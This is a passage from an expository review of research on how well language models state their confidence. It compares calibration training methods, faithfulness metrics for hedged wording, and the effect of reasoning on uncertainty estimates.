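CalibSFT improved the Brier score of all five methods and raised their AUROC by 0.01 to 0.05. Accuracy on these questions was about 45%, so a model that stated 45% every time would have had a Brier score of about 0.25. All five methods did worse than that without CalibSFT and only 0.01 to 0.03 better with it. The comparison favors the constant unfairly, because nobody knows a model's accuracy on new questions in advance, but it shows how much of the benefit of confidence training can disappear when the subject changes.

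### What each method needs

| Method | Answers marked right or wrong | Responses per training question | Access to the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| SaySelf | yes | 100, then reinforcement learning | weights |
| Combined reward | yes | 32 | weights |
| ConfTuner | yes | 1 | weights |
| CalibSFT | yes | 50, then reinforcement learning | weights |
| Penalty stated in the question | only to score the test | none | text |

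ConfTuner needs by far the least compute of the training methods, while CalibSFT requires much of the sampling that ConfTuner avoids. Training requires access to a model's weights, but Li and colleagues partly got around this by training Llama to judge answers from GPT-4o, whose weights are not public. On the four datasets not used in training, Llama's confidence had an average ECE of 0.09, compared with 0.14 for GPT-4o's own. AUROC rose only from 0.57 to 0.60, and Llama's confidence may not reflect uncertainty that only GPT-4o could report.

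Unlike semantic entropy, all the training methods need answers marked right or wrong. But a trained model states its confidence in a single response, and it can in principle learn to state low confidence in an error that it repeats in every sample, where semantic entropy is zero. On TruthfulQA, where models tend to repeat misconceptions, ConfTuner raised the AUROC of stated confidence from 0.54 to 0.57 for Llama, from 0.65 to 0.69 for Qwen and from 0.55 to 0.69 for Ministral, although none of the three had trained on questions of that kind.

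## Whether a model's words of doubt match its own behaviour

Most of the tests described so far compare a model's confidence with the truth. Other tests compare the confidence its wording expresses with how consistently it gives the same answer when asked again. Researchers call the wording faithful when the two match.

A model's stated confidence can match how consistently it gives an answer without matching how likely that answer is to be true, and vice versa. Suppose a model says in every sample that the Great Wall of China is visible from the Moon. If it sounds certain, its wording is faithful to its behaviour, but its confidence is misplaced because the claim is false. If it adds that the claim has only a 5% chance of being true, the number is reasonable but doesn't reflect the fact that the model always gives the same answer. *Can Large Language Models Faithfully Express Their Intrinsic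 Uncertainty in Words?* (Yona, Aharoni and Geva, 2024) makes the same point with a hypothetical model that has learned falsehoods from conspiracy channels.

A perfectly calibrated model can still state a confidence that does not match its own behaviour. A model that states 60% confidence after every answer and is right 60% of the time has an expected calibration error (ECE) of zero. But if, when asked again, it would repeat half of its answers every time and the other half only one time in five, 60% understates its consistency on the first half and overstates it on the second.

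Yona, Geva and Matias (2026), in *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward*, argue that developers should aim for faithful wording because it is more achievable. A model may be unable to tell which of its consistent answers are false, but how much its answers vary depends only on the model itself. They also simulate a model that is wrong 25% of the time and whose confidence has an AUROC of 0.71. Cutting its error rate to 5% by refusing doubtful questions would discard 52% of its right answers, whereas hedging would keep them all. However, hedging leaves the reader to decide which answers to rely on, and it does not help with errors the model repeats consistently.

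### Scoring the wording

Yona and colleagues' 2024 method compares how decisive a claim sounds with how often the model contradicts it:

1. The model answers a question, and a second model, Gemini Ultra, picks out the claim.
2. Gemini Ultra rates the claim's decisiveness from 0 to 1, which is the probability that a reader would give it from the wording alone.
3. The model answers the question 20 more times. The share of new answers that don't contradict the claim is the model's confidence in it.
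4. Faithfulness is 1 minus the gap between decisiveness and confidence, averaged over the claims in the response.

Suppose a model says that the cancer drug sotorasib targets KRAS G12C, but gives G12D in 8 of the 20 new answers. Its confidence in G12C is 0.6. If it stated G12C as plain fact, its decisiveness is 1 and its faithfulness is 0.6. If it wrote "I think it's G12C, but I'm not sure", and readers take that to mean 60%, its faithfulness is 1. If it wrote "I have no idea, maybe G12C", which readers might take to mean 20%, its faithfulness is 0.6 again.

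Checking for contradiction avoids false alarms like the one semantic entropy raised over BSkyB's launch date, because "1998" and "1 October 1998" don't contradict each other.

A model that is nearly always consistent could score well just by sounding certain. The researchers therefore sort answers into ten groups by confidence, average the faithfulness within each group, then average the ten results. A model that always sounds certain then scores about 0.5.

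Yona and colleagues tested three Gemini models, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on questions about obscure subjects and on real Google searches. Without special instructions, all five scored between 0.52 and 0.57. They expressed no doubt, although even the most consistent model had an average confidence of only about 0.8 on the obscure subjects. Asking the models to hedge when unsure raised Gemini Ultra's score on the obscure subjects to 0.70. Adding examples of suitable hedges raised GPT-4's score to 0.63. But the models still hedged on some answers they gave consistently and stated some inconsistent ones as fact.

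The paper's baseline of 0.5 for wording that ignores confidence is too low. If all ten groups contain answers, a model that words every claim as if it were 50% sure is off by only 0.25 on average, so it scores 0.75 without distinguishing one answer from another. Wording that fully reverses the model's confidence would score about 0.5, the same as constant certainty, although *Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty* (2025) describes its score as 0. Even the worst possible wording would score about 0.25.

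### What better prompts can achieve

*MetaFaith* (Liu, Yona and colleagues, 2025) applied a similar measure to 16 models and ten sets of questions. Average scores ranged from 0.36 to 0.54 without special instructions, and from 0.50 to 0.62 with the best of several simple requests to express doubt. The exact wording of the request mattered little.

The researchers then had GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet write longer instructions based on metacognition, the ability to monitor one's own thinking. The instructions describe the model as good at sensing its own uncertainty and include examples of hedging phrases. They raised average scores by up to 0.24 compared with a simple request and had little effect on accuracy. Human raters preferred the resulting responses in 83% of comparisons.

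Liu and colleagues removed the description of metacognition from the instructions and kept the hedging phrases, to find out which part helped. The table shows scores on questions about obscure subjects, with instructions written by GPT-4o.

| Model | Simple request | With hedging phrases | With phrases and metacognition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.60 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.75 |
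| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.63 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.53 | 0.69 | 0.72 |

The hedging phrases alone produced between about half and five sixths of the gain. Describing metacognition helped further, but no model scored above the 0.75 that a model could get by always expressing half-certainty. The models may have learned to match their words to their behaviour, or they may just have become less decisive. Reporting the correlation between decisiveness and confidence under these instructions would help to distinguish these explanations.

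The paper also concludes that methods for calibrating confidence against the truth can make wording less faithful. With one such method, SAR, faithfulness scores fell from 0.51–0.62 to 0.10–0.17. But scores below 0.25 are possible only if some of the ten confidence groups are empty, so the measure itself probably caused part of the fall. SAR also estimates uncertainty from token probabilities. If the researchers used it in place of agreement between samples, the fall reflects a change in how confidence was estimated more than a change in the model's words. Another method, which rescales confidence with a temperature setting, raised the score in 8 of 16 cases and lowered it in 5.

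### Does variation show self-knowledge?

Semantic entropy detected errors better than P(True) did. From this, Farquhar and colleagues suggest that models are better at knowing what they don't know than earlier work had argued, but "they just don't know they know what they don't know". That is, a model may have information about its own ignorance that it can't report.

The comparison was a fairly strong test of self-report because the prompt for P(True) listed the sampled answers, so the model had much the same evidence as the software that computed the entropy. The model's own judgement was still less useful than grouping the answers and measuring their spread.

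Variation in a model's answers to the same question doesn't show that the model knows anything about itself. An outside observer can infer the model's ignorance from that variation even if the model contains no record of it. Similarly, a person who steps on a bathroom scale ten times and sees a different weight each time can tell that the scale is faulty, though nothing in the scale detects the fault.

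Semantic entropy probes can predict from a single hidden state, before the model answers, whether its answers will vary, so some sign of that variation is already inside the model. But a probe reads this signal from outside. To show self-knowledge in a stronger sense, researchers would need evidence that the model itself uses the signal when it describes its doubt, and that it predicts its own failures better than another model could. Kadavath and colleagues compared two models on questions that only one of them could answer, and found only a small advantage of this kind in each model's forecasts.

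### Reasoning before stating confidence

Perhaps a model can work out its uncertainty only by exploring possible answers. Podolak and Verma (2025), in *Read Your Own Mind*, tested this idea on 270 questions with a 32-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek R1, a reasoning model. To control how long the model reasoned before stating its answer and confidence, they cut the reasoning off at a fixed number of tokens. If the reasoning ended early, they added the word "Wait" to make the model continue.

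For semantic entropy, the model gave ten short answers to each question without reasoning first. These came to about 220 tokens in total, so the researchers compared them with a single answer given after about 220 tokens of reasoning. The table shows each method's AUROC.

| Questions | Stated confidence, no reasoning | Stated confidence, after reasoning | Semantic entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 0.56 | 0.72 | 0.88 |
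| Factual recall | 0.66 | 0.84 | 0.89 |
| Mathematics | 0.59 | 0.73 | 0.86 |

On factual questions, reasoning hardly changed accuracy (51% without it, 53% with it), so AUROC improved because the model judged its answers better, not because it answered better. On mathematics, stated confidence needed about 3,500 tokens of reasoning to come close to semantic entropy, but reasoning also doubled the model's accuracy.

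One example shows how reasoning might help. Asked where the Fitzwilliam Museum is, the model considered London, settled on Cambridge, then considered Oxford but rejected it because Oxford has the Ashmolean Museum. It answered Cambridge with 95% confidence. Podolak and Verma think a long chain of reasoning lets a model sample its own alternatives, much as the semantic entropy method does from outside the model, and that the final percentage summarises those alternatives.

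GPT-4o-mini was given DeepSeek's reasoning, and it listed the possible answers and predicted which one DeepSeek would choose. The entropy of that prediction served as a measure of doubt. With the longest reasoning, this measure had an AUROC of 0.84, compared with 0.85 for DeepSeek's own stated confidence. The two measures were only moderately correlated (0.57).

This test is flawed because the prompt required GPT-4o-mini to add the correct answer to its list, even if DeepSeek's reasoning never mentioned it. In those cases, the list could include an extra plausible option, which might raise the entropy on questions that DeepSeek got wrong. GPT-4o-mini could also draw on its own knowledge of the subject.

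The results don't establish the researchers' further conclusion that the model has no hidden signal of uncertainty to report until it has explored its answers. The model might have such a signal but be unable to put it into words, and the semantic entropy probes point to a signal of this kind in other models. Seeing alternative answers isn't always enough either, since P(True) did worse than semantic entropy even with the sampled answers in its prompt. DeepSeek might also have benefited from using related facts, as it did with the Ashmolean, or from the prompt's instruction to keep re-evaluating its confidence.

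Yona, Geva and Matias report that Yoon and colleagues (2025) found reasoning models better at expressing their confidence, but they note that such models hallucinate more. Training a model to reason doesn't guarantee that it will express its confidence better, though. When Damani and colleagues rewarded Qwen2.5 only for right answers, its stated confidence no longer distinguished right answers from wrong ones.

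### Reasoning that only sounds doubtful

Reasoning models often write phrases such as "wait" and "let me check", which readers may take as signs of doubt. *Quantifying Faithful Confidence Expression in Large Reasoning Models* (Gani, Meskin and colleagues, 2026) measured whether such wording matches a model's internal confidence at each step of its reasoning.

They estimated that confidence in three ways. One combines token probabilities with information from hidden states and carries some confidence over from earlier steps. Another uses only the probabilities of the most likely next tokens. The third keeps the reasoning up to a given step, has the model continue from there ten times, and counts how many continuations are consistent with the original step. This avoids comparing whole chains of reasoning, which may reach the same answer through different steps.

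The researchers compared ordinary chat models with versions also trained on long reasoning examples from DeepSeek-R1, to isolate the effect of reasoning training. The table shows results on graduate-level questions, using the estimate that includes hidden states. The faithfulness score is a revised version of the 2024 measure.

| Model | Decisiveness | Internal confidence | Faithfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
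| Llama 3.1 8B, chat | 0.80 | 0.84 | 0.82 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, reasoning | 0.46 | 0.89 | 0.53 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, chat | 0.96 | 0.91 | 0.88 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, reasoning | 0.58 | 0.93 | 0.64 |

Reasoning training made both models sound much less certain, although their measured confidence rose slightly. They seem to have copied the hesitant style of their training examples. The chat models scored well because they were confident and sounded confident, but the score doesn't measure whether they were right.

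Gani and colleagues' result is compatible with Podolak and Verma's. Podolak and Verma tested whether a number at the end of the reasoning separated right answers from wrong ones, while Gani and colleagues tested whether the wording during the reasoning matched internal confidence. A model could output "wait" regardless of its internal confidence and still produce a useful percentage at the end.

The token-based estimates may also overstate confidence in hesitant passages. A model that habitually writes "Wait, maybe it's 12" can give every word a high probability without being confident that the answer is 12. Any verdict on whether a model's words are faithful also depends on which estimate of its confidence researchers choose. Across steps, the rank correlation between decisiveness and confidence was 0.45 for the estimate based only on token probabilities, 0.21 for the one that includes hidden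 states and 0.16 for agreement between continuations.

The instructions from *MetaFaith* made the reasoning models' answers more accurate but left average faithfulness almost unchanged. Different training had a large effect. On a set of difficult expert questions, Qwen3-8B scored 0.55 on the token-based measure, while a version trained from the same base model on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning scored 0.79. That version sounded more decisive and had lower token confidence, so its decisiveness and token confidence were closer together. Gani and colleagues conclude that a model's faithfulness can't be predicted from its size or accuracy.

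### Signals that the words leave out

If a model's hidden states contain signs of doubt that its words omit, a system that reads those states should detect errors better than stated confidence does. Damani and colleagues found the opposite. Training a model with a combined reward for answers and confidence mostly worked better than training a second model to judge the answers. Xu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When Words Fall Short*, think such second models were trained for too long. In their own test, the Brier score of such a model on unfamiliar subjects worsened from 0.184 to 0.258 as training continued, because the model fitted its training examples too closely.

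The second model reads the question and the response, and a small added layer turns its last hidden state into a confidence score. With shorter training, its AUROC was 0.161 higher than that of confidence stated after training with the combined reward, and 0.078 higher on subjects outside the training data.

The researchers then combined this judge with the answering model's written reasoning, in a method called IPoET that alternates between two steps:

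1. They keep the judge fixed and train the answering model. It earns a point for a right answer and loses the squared gap between the judge's confidence and the outcome, so it has a reason to write reasoning that makes errors easier to spot.
2. They keep the answering model fixed, collect new responses from it, mark them right or wrong, and use them to retrain the judge.

Alternating training raised AUROC by up to 0.043 on questions like those in training, compared with using a judge without it. The final confidence comes from the judge, so the answering model never has to state a number. The judge did worse on most measures when the answering model was trained to write an explicit assessment of its own confidence. The written reasoning helped the judge, but the model's comments on its own reliability may have added noise.

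These results show that stated confidence leaves out information that would help predict errors, but not that the answering model had that information and failed to express it. The judge is a full language model trained on answers marked right or wrong, so it may have learned to recognise mistakes itself. It also predicts whether an answer is correct, not whether the answering model would repeat it. If a simple probe on the unchanged answering model could predict errors, that would be better evidence that the model already contained the information.

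Liang and colleagues argue that information is lost between hidden states and meanings. They also consider an earlier stage, where the components of each layer add updates to the hidden state. Updates in opposite directions may cancel out, and the total then doesn't show how much they differed. By the time a model has written "I'm fairly sure", much of what an observer could have measured earlier may be gone.

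Measurements from an earlier stage aren't always better, however. When the researchers asked a small Qwen model for an opinion, its token probabilities were spread over many phrasings, but the answers all took the same position. Comparing the answers' meanings showed this agreement more clearly. Kossen and colleagues' probes read the hidden state directly, but detected errors less well than semantic entropy computed from ten answers. A signal may be present but hard for either the model or an observer to extract.

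Finding an internal signal of uncertainty also doesn't show that it influences what the model writes. Yona, Geva and Matias warn that a model could learn to imitate faithful doubt with a simple rule, such as hedging whenever a question mentions something obscure. This worry is realistic because models' confidence ratings partly follow how famous a subject is. Researchers could test whether the signal has an effect by shifting the hidden state in the direction associated with uncertainty while keeping the question and proposed answer the same. If the model's words then became more doubtful, its stated doubt would depend at least partly on that signal, not only on the question's wording.
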